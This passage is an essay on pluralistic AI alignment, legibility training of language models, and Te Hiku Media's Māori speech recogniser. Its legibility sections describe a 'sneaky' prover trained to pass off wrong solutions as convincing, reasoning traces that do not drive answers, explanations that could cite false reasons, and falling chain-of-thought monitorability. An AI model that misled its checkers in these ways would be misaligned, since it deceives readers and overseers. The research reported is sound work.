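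In *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, the philosopher Travis LaCroix (2026) doubts that a shared standard can be both universal and useful. As a standard has to satisfy more people, they have less in common, until they share only words like "justice" and "welfare", which are too vague to direct a machine. If each of 20 communities had a 90% chance of accepting a detailed rule, independently of the others, the chance that all 20 would accept it would be only about 12%. A defender of a minimum standard can answer that it needs agreement on a few limits, not on everything people want.

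LaCroix would ask whether a system is aligned enough, for whom and with what trade-offs, instead of simply whether it is aligned. He argues that alignment can fail because a system pursues a poor substitute for the real goal, because people cannot see or check what it does, or because it serves some people to the detriment of others. Agreeing on a fair procedure for choosing values could reduce the third problem but would not solve the other two, and people with more power and expertise would still have more influence over the procedure.

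### Dividing an inheritance

Suppose a widower in an invented country asks a chatbot how to divide 120,000 euros among his two sons and two daughters. Civil law divides the money equally if he leaves no will. The religious law his family follows gives a son twice a daughter's share, while family custom gives everything to the sons. He may write a will, but civil law guarantees each child at least half of an equal share, or 15,000 euros.

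| Rule | Each son | Each daughter | Would a court uphold such a will? |
|---|---|---|---|
| civil law | 30,000 | 30,000 | yes |
| religious law | 40,000 | 20,000 | yes |
| family custom | 60,000 | 0 | no, each daughter could claim 15,000 |

Under a single global standard of equal treatment, the chatbot recommends 30,000 euros each and refuses to draft anything else. The daughters do best if he takes this advice. But if he wants to follow his faith, as the law allows, he may turn to a relative who doesn't mention the daughters' rights at all.

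Full local adaptation requires the chatbot to decide which community to follow. If it follows the state, it recommends equal shares, and if it follows the faith, two to one. If it follows the family's custom, it drafts a will that leaves the daughters nothing, part of which they can overturn in court. A daughter who asks the same chatbot what she will inherit may hear only that custom gives her nothing.

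Under the minimum standard that Kazeev and Phan propose, the chatbot explains all three rules, warns the father that a will based on custom would partly fail, and asks what he wants. It drafts the religious will if he chooses it, but will not help him hide savings from his daughters. It also tells a daughter about her 15,000 euros if she asks. This is an advantage over full adaptation because the father is the user and his daughters are affected persons. The chatbot gives a daughter the same facts as her father, so she can contest the will.

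Her legal right may still not protect her from her family. Suppose the country lets heirs give up their shares, and after the father's death the sons ask the chatbot to write a letter inviting their sisters to do so. The letter could be accurate, honest and lawful, and the sisters might sign because they would lose their brothers' support if they refused.

Political philosophers have long debated this problem of minorities within a community. A well-known example is the 1978 US Supreme Court case *Santa Clara Pueblo v. Martinez*. The Pueblo, a Native American people, accepted the children of men who married outsiders as members but excluded those of women who did. The court held that federal courts could not hear the women's challenge, largely out of respect for the Pueblo's self-government. The philosopher Will Kymlicka generally supports protecting a community from outsiders, but not letting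 it restrict its own members. On his view, a chatbot could respect the family's faith without helping the brothers put pressure on their sisters. But it would have to recognise the pressure, perhaps from only a polite request for a letter.

The outcome also depends on the country's law. If civil law guaranteed the daughters nothing, the chatbot could draft the will that follows custom without breaking any of the four parts of the minimum. Kazeev and Phan would probably dislike this, since they list gender roles among the values they want to exclude. But they also say that no external benchmark settles such questions, so by their own test unequal shares are a permissible local value wherever the law allows them. If they added equal treatment to the minimum, the chatbot would have to refuse the religious will too, and the minimum would become a single global standard on inheritance.

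## An experiment on what readable reasoning costs in accuracy

Kazeev and Phan want every AI system to be accurate and honest, but an accurate and honest system can still give an answer that its reader can't check. An output is legible if a reader can check it and spot its errors. Legibility is narrower than intelligibility, because a reader may be able to confirm that an answer is right without learning how the system arrived at it. In 2024, researchers at OpenAI compared two ways of training a language model and found that the method that kept the model's solutions legible left it less accurate than the other method did. They called this loss a legibility tax.

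### Solutions that only had to be right

Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, trained a model from the GPT-4 family to solve school mathematics problems and write out its working. They first rewarded it only for correct final answers. Its accuracy rose sharply, but its solutions grew longer because it solved each problem in several ways. Later in training, the solutions became largely unintelligible, though the final answers were still mostly correct.

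To measure legibility, the researchers gave solutions to 75 paid contractors, who had 45 seconds to decide whether each one was correct, without a calculator or scratch paper. Half the solutions were wrong, so guessing would have scored about 50%. The researchers left out problems that the model always or never solved, and dropped four contractors who did no better than chance. They collected 15,983 judgements.

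The contractors could reliably judge whether solutions written before this training were correct. They took longer to judge the later solutions and made nearly twice as many errors, according to OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024). Their accuracy fell most on problems the model often got wrong, where readers most need to notice mistakes.

The time limit probably explains part of this. A long solution is harder to check in 45 seconds even if every line is clear, and contractors with ten minutes might have done much better. But people who rely on a chatbot's answers are often in a hurry too.

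### Training against a weaker reader

Kirchner and colleagues then tried to train the model to write solutions that were both correct and easy to check. They called this model the prover and added a much smaller model, the verifier, to judge its solutions. The verifier stood in for a human reader.

Let *x* be a problem, *π(x)* the prover's solution and *v* the verifier's score, from 0 (wrong) to 1 (right). Write *correct(x, z)* = 1 if solution *z* ends in the right answer and 0 otherwise. The prover is checkable if two conditions hold:

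- Completeness: for every *x*, *correct(x, π(x))* = *v(x, π(x))* = 1. The prover always solves the problem, and the verifier always accepts the solution.
- Soundness: for every *x* and every prover *π′* of the same kind, if *correct(x, π′(x))* = 0, then *v(x, π′(x))* = 0. No similar model can get the verifier to accept a wrong solution.

A verifier that accepts everything would satisfy completeness. Soundness rules out such a verifier, but it requires someone to look for wrong solutions that fool the verifier. The researchers therefore had the prover play two roles, a "helpful" prover that tried to write correct, convincing solutions and a "sneaky" one that tried to write convincing solutions with wrong answers.

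In each round of training, the researchers first trained a fresh verifier on right and wrong solutions from all the earlier provers, with the same Bradley–Terry formula used to train reward models on people's choices. They then trained a fresh prover against that verifier. Tricks that had worked on one verifier became training examples for the next, so the sneaky prover had to find new ones.

For each problem, the prover wrote a batch of solutions. Its reward for each solution depended on how far the verifier's score was above or below the batch's average. The scores in this table are invented.

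| Solution | Score relative to average | Reward in the helpful role | Reward in the sneaky role |
|---|---|---|---|
| right and clear | +1.5 | +1.5 | −1.5 |
| wrong but plausible | +0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 |
| right but confusing | −0.8 | −1 | −1 |
| wrong and confusing | −1.2 | −1 | −1 |

Here the reward penalises the helpful prover more for a correct solution that confuses the verifier than for a plausible wrong one, which may partly explain the loss of accuracy. Kirchner and colleagues also tried a reward that put correctness first, but training went worse. They suspect that the helpful and sneaky roles quickly developed different styles, so the verifier could learn to recognise the sneaky prover's style instead of its mistakes.

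They also proved that an idealised version of the game reaches equilibrium only where completeness and soundness both hold. The proof assumes that a prover can be any function from problems to solutions, which isn't true of any real model, so it explains the design but doesn't guarantee the same result in practice.

### What the training achieved

The contractors judged the helpful prover's solutions more accurately and quickly as the rounds went on. By the end, its solutions were as legible as those from before training, and many more of them were correct. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) puts its accuracy at about 60%, compared with about 80% for the model trained only to be right. According to OpenAI's summary, the helpful prover achieved half of the improvement that training for correctness alone produced. Together, these figures imply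 that the model started at about 40%.

The sneaky prover's mistakes became harder to spot. In one problem, Aliya is 3, Shawna is three times as old as Aliya, and Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna, so he is 45. In the first round, the sneaky prover wrote that five times nine is 36. By the third round, it multiplied Aliya's age by five instead of three, which made Shawna 15, and then correctly calculated that her father was 75. A reader who checked only the arithmetic would find nothing wrong. The contractors also caught fewer of the later mistakes, but the pilot had only ten people. They saw the rounds in order over a month, so tiredness may explain some of the decline.

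The results depended heavily on the verifier's size. The method worked when the verifier was trained with between about a thousandth and a sixtieth of the prover's computing power. With a verifier ten times smaller than that range, the prover became weak and hard to follow, perhaps because the verifier could not judge the solutions. With a verifier as large as the prover, the solutions were accurate but illegible. This suggests that a model learns to write clearly only when its reader needs clear writing and is able to use it.

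Kirchner and colleagues warn that they may have overestimated how much accuracy a model loses when its reasoning must be readable, because their prover used the same text to work out the answer and to justify it. They suggest that one model could find the answer and a second could write an explanation for readers.

### A solver and a translator

Kim and Lee built such a system. They first trained a solver only to get the right answer, then trained a translator to rewrite the solver's solutions in a form that a verifier could check. They also loosened the definition of completeness to require only that the verifier accept solutions with correct answers, so a system can be checkable even if it sometimes gets the answer wrong.

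They tested it on 1,024 school mathematics problems.

| Model | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| before training | 9.6% |
| solver | 57.0% |
| solver with translator | 56.9% |
| one prover trained with a method similar to OpenAI's | 22.3% |

The translator kept the solver's answer 99.8% of the time, and accuracy differed by about one problem. On these figures, the loss of accuracy from making reasoning readable has almost disappeared.

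The comparison with the older method may exaggerate the benefit of separating the two jobs. The older method kept only about a quarter of the solver's improvement in this test, compared with half in OpenAI's experiment. Kim and Lee acknowledge that this may be because their single prover had to write its proof without reasoning first. The solver had room to reason, which may explain some of the gap.

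The models were also small and old. The solver and the translator were versions of a Llama 2 model from 2023 with seven billion parameters, and the verifier had about a fifth as many. The gap between them is much narrower than in OpenAI's experiment, and nothing like the gap between a leading model and a member of the public. Kim and Lee also ran no human test. They observe that the translations became shorter and better structured, but they don't know whether people would make fewer mistakes when checking them.

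Testing with human readers matters because a legible model is useful only if better checking makes up for any lost accuracy. Suppose readers misjudge 30% of the solutions from a model trained only to be correct and 15% of those from a legible model, roughly the ratio that OpenAI reported. The table shows the results for 100 answers from each system. The last row assumes that a translator removes the loss of accuracy and that its readers do as well as the legible model's readers.

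| System | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Share of accepted answers that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| trained only to be right (80% accurate) | 56 | 6 | 10% |
| trained to be checkable (60% accurate) | 51 | 6 | 11% |
| solver with translator (80% accurate) | 68 | 3 | 4% |

With these invented error rates, the loss of accuracy cancels the whole benefit of legibility. Readers catch a larger share of the checkable model's mistakes, but that model makes twice as many mistakes as the other one. Avoiding the loss would halve the number of wrong answers that readers miss, so Kim and Lee's result would be valuable if it held for large models and human readers.

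### What a translation leaves out

Kim and Lee call a translation "faithful" if it ends in the same answer as the solver's solution, even if the steps in between are completely different. If the solver guessed the answer or recognised the problem from its training data, the translator can still write a tidy derivation.

This hardly matters in mathematics, because a valid proof establishes the answer however someone first thought of it, but it matters much more when a system makes a decision about a person. If a language model refused an applicant because of her district, a translator could still write her a letter citing her debts instead, with every figure correct. That letter would not give her the principles "actually applied" to her data, which the CJEU requires.

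Wrong answers are a further problem. The solver was wrong 43% of the time, and the translator has to keep its answer. In the idealised version of the game, translating a wrong answer is the same task as the sneaky translator's. In the actual training, a translation of a wrong answer loses at most about 1.7 points if the verifier finds it more convincing than average, and 2 points if less convincing. The translator therefore gains nothing by making a wrong answer look plainly wrong.

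### Whether the written reasons produced the answer

Many language models now write out their reasoning before they answer. In *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) tested whether this text shows how the models reached their answers. Like OpenAI's first prover, the models they studied were rewarded only for correct final answers.

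Their first measure is the causal importance of the reasoning. They cut the text off after each word or word fragment and made the model answer immediately. If *p*ₖ is the probability of its final answer after *k* of the *T* pieces, the measure is

CIR = (1/*T*) × Σ JS(*p*ₖ, *p*_T)

The Jensen–Shannon divergence (JS) measures how far apart two probabilities are and is zero if they are equal. Suppose the probability that a model will refuse an application is 90% before it writes any reasons and stays at 90% as it writes them. Every term is then zero, so the reasons made no difference to the refusal.

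The second measure is sufficiency. Yu and colleagues removed the final answer from the reasoning and asked another model, GPT-4o mini, to work out the answer from what remained, once with the original question and once without it. If GPT-4o mini gave the same answer both times, they counted the reasoning as sufficient on its own.

The researchers trained a model with three billion parameters on 40 kinds of puzzle. Causal importance fell during training on 19 of them and ended close to zero on 18. Sufficiency fell on 17. On puzzles where both ended low, the model did about five percentage points better on average when trained to answer without reasoning. On the other puzzles, it did 18 points worse without reasoning. The written reasoning was therefore essential on some puzzles but unnecessary on others, and a reader could not tell which from the accuracy of the answers.

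Yu and colleagues also found two ways to improve the reasoning. Adding a reward for either measure raised both and left accuracy about the same. Showing the model worked examples from a more capable model before training helped even more. On eight puzzles where its reasoning had been nearly useless, 64 examples raised sufficiency from below 0.1 to about 0.65. Accuracy also rose rather than falling, though the examples may also have taught the model how to solve the puzzles.

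These results suggest that small models can reason readably without losing accuracy, but the measures are lenient. Reasoning can count as sufficient even if it skips steps that GPT-4o mini can fill in but an ordinary reader can't. A high causal score also doesn't rule out a hidden reason. Even if a model's answer depends on what it wrote about an applicant's debts, her district may have influenced which debts it mentioned.

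### Evidence from larger models

Larger models show a weak version of the same conflict between accuracy and legibility. In *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026) gave two much weaker models growing portions of the reasoning from 12 publicly downloadable models, and recorded how often the weaker models could finish the problem. The more accurate a model was, the less its reasoning tended to help, with a correlation of −0.39. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B was the most accurate but ranked eleventh for helpfulness. However, Kimi K2 Thinking ranked third for accuracy and first for helpfulness, so an accurate model can write reasoning that weaker models can use.

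Reasoning that helps a weak model may still be a poor explanation for a person. Three of the five most helpful models, including Kimi K2 Thinking, wrote about 4,000 to 5,000 words or word fragments per problem, repeated themselves and often changed course. *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?* (2025) reports experiments in which people rated summaries and after-the-fact explanations of the reasoning of DeepSeek R1, a Chinese model, as easier to understand than the original text. This is awkward for companies, because the versions people prefer are further removed from whatever produced the answer. The makers of several leading commercial models already release only summaries, so Roytburg and colleagues could not test those models.

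Developers also read this text to catch misbehaving models. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra, the company's flagship, is harder to monitor this way than its predecessor. Wang, Low and colleagues expect the problem to grow as models become more capable (*What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, 2026).

### The older dispute over tables of data

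Many decisions about people don't involve a language model. A credit score or a welfare check usually starts from a table with one row per person. Specialists have argued since the 1990s about whether a readable model of such data must be less accurate.

An early American project tried to predict which pneumonia patients would die. A neural network was clearly more accurate than logistic regression, a simpler method that adds up weighted facts. But a readable set of rules learned from the same kind of data showed that patients with asthma were less likely to die, because hospitals had treated them more intensively. A system that sent them home as low-risk could have killed them. The researchers chose logistic regression, despite its lower accuracy, because they could not tell what else the network had learned. In 2015 Rich Caruana and colleagues applied a forerunner of Amsterdam's explainable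 boosting machine to pneumonia records. It was about as accurate as the opaque models they tested, and doctors could see the asthma effect and correct it.

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019 that this is normal when a table's columns have clear meanings. One of her examples is a model that predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again from a few short rules about age, sex and previous offences. It is about as accurate as COMPAS, a commercial score that some American courts use. She concluded that nobody should use an opaque model for such serious decisions and try to explain it afterwards.

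Newer comparisons support both sides. Sven Kruschel and colleagues (2025) tested seven kinds of readable model and seven common alternatives on 20 datasets, and found no strict trade-off between accuracy and readability. That year, Noah Hollmann and colleagues published TabPFN, a neural network trained on millions of artificial tables. It beat carefully tuned versions of the usual methods on datasets of up to 10,000 rows, a limit that would cover Amsterdam's 3,400 past investigations, but nobody can read its calculations the way they could read Amsterdam's curves. If readable models have only caught up with the older methods, they may now be slightly behind again on small tables.

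Rudin's argument is stronger if the loss of accuracy is small than if it is large. Accuracy in these comparisons also means how well a model reproduces the labels in a dataset. If those labels reflect investigators' prejudices, as Amsterdam's may have done, a slightly more accurate model might only copy the prejudices more closely. A readable model gives officials a chance to notice the copied prejudices.

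The language model experiments concern a different loss of accuracy. Requiring a readable model for tabular data limits what the system can compute, while legibility training changes what a language model writes and leaves its calculations as opaque as before. Evidence that one loss is small therefore gives little reason to think the other is.

### The readers nobody tested

None of these experiments measured whether an untrained person affected by a system can follow its reasoning. Kim and Lee, Yu and colleagues, and Roytburg and colleagues all used language models as readers. OpenAI used human contractors, but they marked school mathematics, had no stake in the answers, and were given every fact they needed in the problem.

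Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues came closer in 2021, in experiments with 3,800 people who estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a model. Participants who could see a simple model's workings were better at predicting its estimates but worse at noticing its large mistakes, apparently because the extra detail distracted them. These participants had nothing at stake either, but the result suggests that a model can be readable without being easier to correct.

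A claimant refused welfare may not be able to follow a weighted sum, but unlike these readers, she can spot a wrong fact about herself. Training for checkability also needs problems with known right answers. School mathematics has plenty of these, but a disputed welfare claim has no known right answer because the claimant and the city disagree about what it is.

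## The proposal to stop making general intelligence the goal of research

A loss of accuracy matters most to developers who want one system to be good at everything. Many of them call this aim artificial general intelligence (AGI), which OpenAI defines as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025) argue in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* that researchers should give up AGI as the single goal of their field. They don't define AGI themselves because one of their objections is that it has no agreed definition.

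### Six traps and three recommendations

Blili-Hamelin and colleagues describe six "traps" that make it harder to choose good research goals. They think AI research already had these problems, but that talk of AGI makes each one worse.

| Trap | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| illusion of consensus | a shared term hides disagreement about goals | journalists, researchers and marketers write about AGI as if everyone meant the same thing by it |
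| supercharging bad science | vague concepts lead to claims that nobody can test | researchers said a model showed "imagination" because it linked objects to their visual context |
| presuming value-neutrality | researchers present a political or ethical choice as a technical one | proposals for measuring "universal intelligence" do not examine the values behind the definition |
| goal lottery | money, fashion or luck decides which goals researchers pursue | researchers chase top scores on popular tests that are a poor guide to real performance |
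| generality debt | developers rely on a tool's flexibility to put off deciding what it is for | engineers can't easily test a system under normal conditions if its makers advertise it for any environment |
| normalised exclusion | affected communities and experts in other fields have no say in the goals | image software labelled Black people as gorillas, and companies still hadn't fixed this eight years later |

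The paper makes three recommendations. First, researchers should state their goals specifically enough for other people to judge whether the goals are worth pursuing. Second, the field should pursue many goals in many ways, for example by sharing computing power more evenly instead of using most of it for AGI. Third, users, data workers, experts in other fields and the people affected should help set the goals.

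Blili-Hamelin and colleagues concede that defining AGI carefully may avoid some of the traps, but they still object to making it the goal. They argue that people usually adopt AGI as a goal because they want one unifying vision, which conflicts with having many specific goals. They also think the words "general" and "intelligence" encourage hype however carefully researchers define them. If the field must have a single goal, they suggest benefiting human beings. But people disagree about what benefits them at least as much as they disagree about AGI, so this goal could easily create another illusion of consensus. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues would rely on democratic discussion to decide what the goal means.

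### The argument about local values

Three of the traps bear directly on local values: presuming value-neutrality, generality debt and normalised exclusion. Together they support the following argument:

1. Any definition of general intelligence ranks some tasks and kinds of behaviour above others, and communities rank them differently.
2. Researchers who pursue generality for its own sake put off saying whose ranking they follow.
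3. The few companies that can afford the largest models then make that choice, and most affected communities have no part in it.
4. People who set goals for a technology that affects everyone should be able to justify those goals to the people affected.
5. Therefore, researchers should replace the single goal of AGI with several specific goals that affected communities help to choose.

The first premise is well supported. *Unsocial Intelligence* (Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart, 2024) compares "intelligent" to "healthy", a word that both describes something and approves of it. OpenAI's definition, for example, counts paid work and leaves out most of what people do for their families. Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak proposed a test in which a machine must enter an average American home and make coffee. This test counts physical skill, which other definitions omit.

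The second and third premises describe how companies currently behave, which could change. A developer could publish the values behind a general model and let communities change some of them. The people affected might also want a general system. If a town's residents said they wanted a chatbot that could help with anything in their own language, the fourth premise would favour building one. The argument also doesn't show that general systems fit local values worse than specific ones, which would require evidence about actual systems.

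### Whether any agent can suit everyone

Minai (2025) writes in *Bounded Alignment* that a "universally aligned, explainable, trustworthy" AGI agent is no more realistic than a human being who fits that description. People disagree about values, so an agent with any definite code of ethics will offend somebody. He proposes aiming instead for bounded alignment, in which almost everyone the agent deals with or affects finds its behaviour almost always acceptable, though not necessarily the best possible.

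This claim is an argument only against expecting perfection. People appoint judges and hire nurses even though nobody is trustworthy to everyone. Intelligibility likewise requires only an explanation that works for the person affected, not a universal one.

Minai also makes an argument that comes closer to counting against generality. A useful agent needs autonomy, creativity and the ability to keep learning, but the same abilities would let it deceive or disobey people, so more capable agents would be harder to keep safe. But he thinks even a robot waiter would need all these abilities, so on his view choosing a narrower job would not avoid the problem. He expects general agents to arrive and wants developers to make them more like animals and teach them values in stages, as parents teach children. His argument concerns agents that act on their own, whereas a program that only turns speech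 into text has no need to pursue its own goals.

Bounded alignment offers little protection to small communities. New Zealand has about 71,000 highly proficient speakers of te reo Māori, the Māori language, or fewer than one in 100,000 of the world's people. An agent could be unacceptable to all of them and still be acceptable to "almost all" humans. The comparison with human beings also fails here, because a town that dislikes its schoolteacher can hire another, whereas a single model may serve hundreds of millions of people.

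### A speech recogniser for te reo Māori

Te Hiku Media, a radio station in the far north of New Zealand, built its own speech recogniser for te reo Māori. The station belongs to five iwi (tribes), according to RNZ, New Zealand's public broadcaster. It had recorded native speakers for decades and wanted to transcribe its archive. In *Māori Speech AI Model Helps Preserve and Promote New Zealand Indigenous Language*, Lee reports for the chip company NVIDIA that 2,500 people contributed more than 300 hours of labelled speech in ten days.

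The main general alternative was Whisper, which OpenAI released in 2022. *Indigenous groups in NZ, US fear colonisation as AI learns languages* (Chandran, 2023) reports that OpenAI trained Whisper on 680,000 hours of audio from the web, including 1,381 hours of te reo Māori. That is about 0.2% of the total. In a post that Willison (2023) quotes, Te Hiku's team asked who had given OpenAI the right to use Indigenous recordings and then release a model based on them.

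Te Hiku keeps control of its data through a licence based on *kaitiakitanga*, or guardianship. Anyone using its speech tools must first sign a legally binding agreement. According to Kukutai's *How Indigenous communities in New Zealand are protecting their data* (2024), the agreement prohibits using the tools for surveillance, tracking, mining Māori data or building collections of Māori text and speech. Under Te Hiku Media's *Papa Reo API Kaitiakitanga License*, people who submit recordings for transcription remain the guardians of those recordings and decide whether Te Hiku may use them to improve its tools.

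*Fit for our purpose, not yours*, by Duncan, Leoni and colleagues, gives the recogniser's size as 120 million parameters, compared with 1,550 million for the largest Whisper models. The recogniser handles New Zealand English as well as Māori, because many Māori speakers switch between the two languages.

### Error rates on two different tests

Researchers measure speech recognition by the word error rate:

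error rate = (wrong words + missing words + added words) / words in the correct transcript

The general recognisers have published results on FLEURS, a public test of about 100 languages that uses translated sentences from Wikipedia. Duncan and colleagues at Te Hiku argue that its Māori section is too poor to use. It has only four speakers, two of whom pronounce the language badly, and the translator made beginners' mistakes, such as describing heavy traffic with a word for physical or emotional weight.

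The speakers also misread some sentences. In one example, a speaker gets 5 of the first 15 words wrong. The test compares the recogniser's output with the written sentence, so a recogniser that transcribed the speech perfectly would have an error rate of 33% on those words.

Te Hiku made its own test from 37 speakers, including four who were born before 1930 and grew up with little English at home. The table gives Te Hiku's results on this test and other recognisers' results on FLEURS. The figures for the three general recognisers come from ElevenLabs, the company that sells Scribe. The other figure comes from *Whisper Small Maori*, a developer's description of a model on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models.

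| Recogniser | Test | Word error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Te Hiku, first version | Te Hiku's own | 27% |
| Te Hiku, 2024 | Te Hiku's own | 10% |
| Gemini Flash 2 | FLEURS | 42.3% |
| Whisper Large v3 | FLEURS | 36.5% |
| Whisper Small, with extra training on Māori | FLEURS | 30.5% |
| Scribe v1 | FLEURS | 15.6% |

The 10% and the 15.6% come from different tests, so they cannot show which recogniser is better. Te Hiku's model even got worse on FLEURS as it improved on native speakers. Scribe makes fewer than half as many errors as Whisper Large v3 on the same test, which shows that commercial recognisers have improved quickly, but the table doesn't show how well Scribe would transcribe an elder from the far north.

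To find out, someone would have to run Scribe on Te Hiku's test, which Te Hiku keeps private to protect the community's control over its language. This is a reasonable precaution, since a company could train on a published test, but it also means outsiders can't check Te Hiku's claims without its cooperation. RNZ's *Why Google Maps can't pronounce Māori place names* (2024) puts the accuracy of Te Hiku's tools at 92%. In the article, Te Hiku's chief executive, Peter-Lucas Jones, calls it unacceptable that global companies still lag behind in te reo pronunciation.

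Te Hiku also defines "local" more narrowly than "Māori". Duncan and colleagues acknowledge that their test favours the speech of the far north. They accepted slightly worse results for some younger speakers in return for better results for native speakers, because the community wanted learners to hear and copy the older way of speaking. A Māori speaker from another region might have chosen differently.

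### The case for general models

The best argument for general models is that communities can share their cost. Suppose a separate recogniser costs 2 million euros per language, while a general one costs 100 million euros to build and 0.1 million to adapt to each language. For *n* languages, separate recognisers cost 2*n* million euros and the general one costs 100 + 0.1*n* million, so the general model is cheaper for 53 languages or more. If a company has already built it for English speakers, a small community saves 1.9 million euros by adapting it instead of building its own recogniser.

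Safety work is similar. Developers have to test whether a chatbot helps people build weapons or encourages suicide, and few small communities could afford to repeat those tests. This argument is much weaker for a speech recogniser, which can cause harm in fewer ways.

Adaptation can also require little training or data. The small Whisper model in the table had only 500 steps of extra training, yet it made fewer errors than a Whisper model about six times its size. Its extra training used sentences from the same source as the test, which probably helped. *Maori text to speech model spurns big tech's values* (2026) describes a synthetic Māori voice that researchers Keegan and Eng built with existing software from under eight hours of recordings, although developers usually recommend hundreds.

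Te Hiku had a large archive, fluent staff and seven years of government research funding from 2020. Most of the world's more than 7,000 languages have nothing comparable. According to The IBR's *Teaching the machines to speak*, Te Hiku's Papa Reo project is meant to share what it has built so that smaller Indigenous language communities can make their own tools and keep their data. That would spread some of the cost without involving a global company, but those communities would still depend on Te Hiku.

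Sharing a model doesn't remove the most laborious local work either. At Te Hiku, one person transcribed each recording and a senior language expert checked the transcript. A community that adapts a general model still needs people who can tell whether the result is right.

### Whether better models fit local norms better

Defenders of general models also expect them to follow local norms better as they improve, but the evidence is mixed. In 2025 Jonathan Rystrøm, Hannah Rose Kirk and Scott Hale compared models' answers in Danish, Dutch, English and Portuguese with survey data on people's values. Among Google's Gemma models, those that were better at a language also matched its speakers' values better. Successive OpenAI models showed no such connection. The consistency of a model's answers predicted the match better than its skill in the language did.

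Newer models may be easier to adapt even if their default values stay the same. In 2024 Yan Tao and colleagues found that five OpenAI models, from GPT-3 to GPT-4o, all gave answers closest to the values of English-speaking and Protestant European countries. Telling the three newest models to answer like a person from a given country brought their answers closer to that country's values for 71% to 81% of countries. But in Agarwal and colleagues' tests, naming the user's country helped much less than extra training did.

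Scale could also make models more alike. Minai cites a finding by Mantas Mazeika and colleagues that larger language models converge on coherent sets of values, some of them disturbing. If they do, a community would have fewer alternatives among the most capable models. The finding is uncertain because it relies on forcing models to choose between options, a method that Khan and colleagues questioned.

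All these studies tested models that companies have since replaced, so they don't show how well the newest ones do. They also measure different things. A more capable model can probably describe more local norms, but it may not follow them unless somebody asks. Te Taka Keegan, one of the two researchers who built the synthetic voice, gives an example in 1News' *What is real?* (2025). Some iwi mark the new year by Matariki (the Pleiades star cluster) and others by Puanga (the star Rigel). He says Māori are comfortable with this difference, but a "colonised" tool would give only one answer. He did not test this on a particular model, and a good chatbot might well mention both. But if a teacher asked for a school calendar without specifying which to use, the chatbot would still have to pick one.

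### Money, technical limits and control

General research competes with local projects for money and attention, but it also helps them. Te Hiku built its speech recogniser with NVIDIA's software and a design that other researchers had developed for speech in general, so it did not need a budget like OpenAI's. Skilled people are harder to find, because most language researchers work on about 20 widely spoken languages. A government could pay more of them to work on other languages without persuading anyone to abandon AGI.

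A technical trade-off can occur within a single model, even one that a community builds for itself. *Solving Failure Modes in the Creation of Trustworthy Language Technologies* (Leoni, Steven and colleagues, 2024) describes an update to Te Hiku's speech recogniser that lowered its overall error rate but made it worse at recognising the local dialect. Speakers in the far north often pronounce "wh" as "h", and the new version wrote *whakamua* (forward) as *haka mua*, which makes no sense. The team suspected the cause was 930 extra hours of English, in which an "h" sound is normally spelled "h".

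Te Hiku held back the release and added about 90 hours of speech from around the country and more than 500 hours of artificial recordings that switched between languages. This fixed the problem and lowered the error rate further. The trade-off was real but avoidable, much like the accuracy that OpenAI's model lost when it had to write legibly. But Te Hiku found the fault only because people who knew the dialect read the transcripts. A global company that looked only at the average error rate would have seen an improvement.

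Greater accuracy cannot restore local control over a system that a company builds elsewhere. According to a summary by Best of AI, Te Hiku significantly lowered Whisper's error rate by giving it extra training in te reo Māori and New Zealand English, but said it would not use such a model in its products, for ethical reasons. Te Hiku's objection to how OpenAI got the recordings would stand even if Whisper made no mistakes. Withdrawing the recordings would also be difficult. In *Māori language governance & removal*, Hugging Face user mmitchell proposes retraining Whisper without the Māori data and releasing it again, because nobody can simply delete one language's recordings from a finished model.

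Giving up AGI as a goal would not solve this problem. Scribe does only one job, yet Māori speakers have no more control over it than Estonia has over OpenAI's rules for ChatGPT. Control depends more on who owns the data and what the law lets other people do with it. Kukutai points out that New Zealand has no law on Māori data sovereignty and that its Privacy Act doesn't recognise collective privacy. Te Hiku's licence binds only the people who sign it, and a company can collect Māori speech from the open web without signing.
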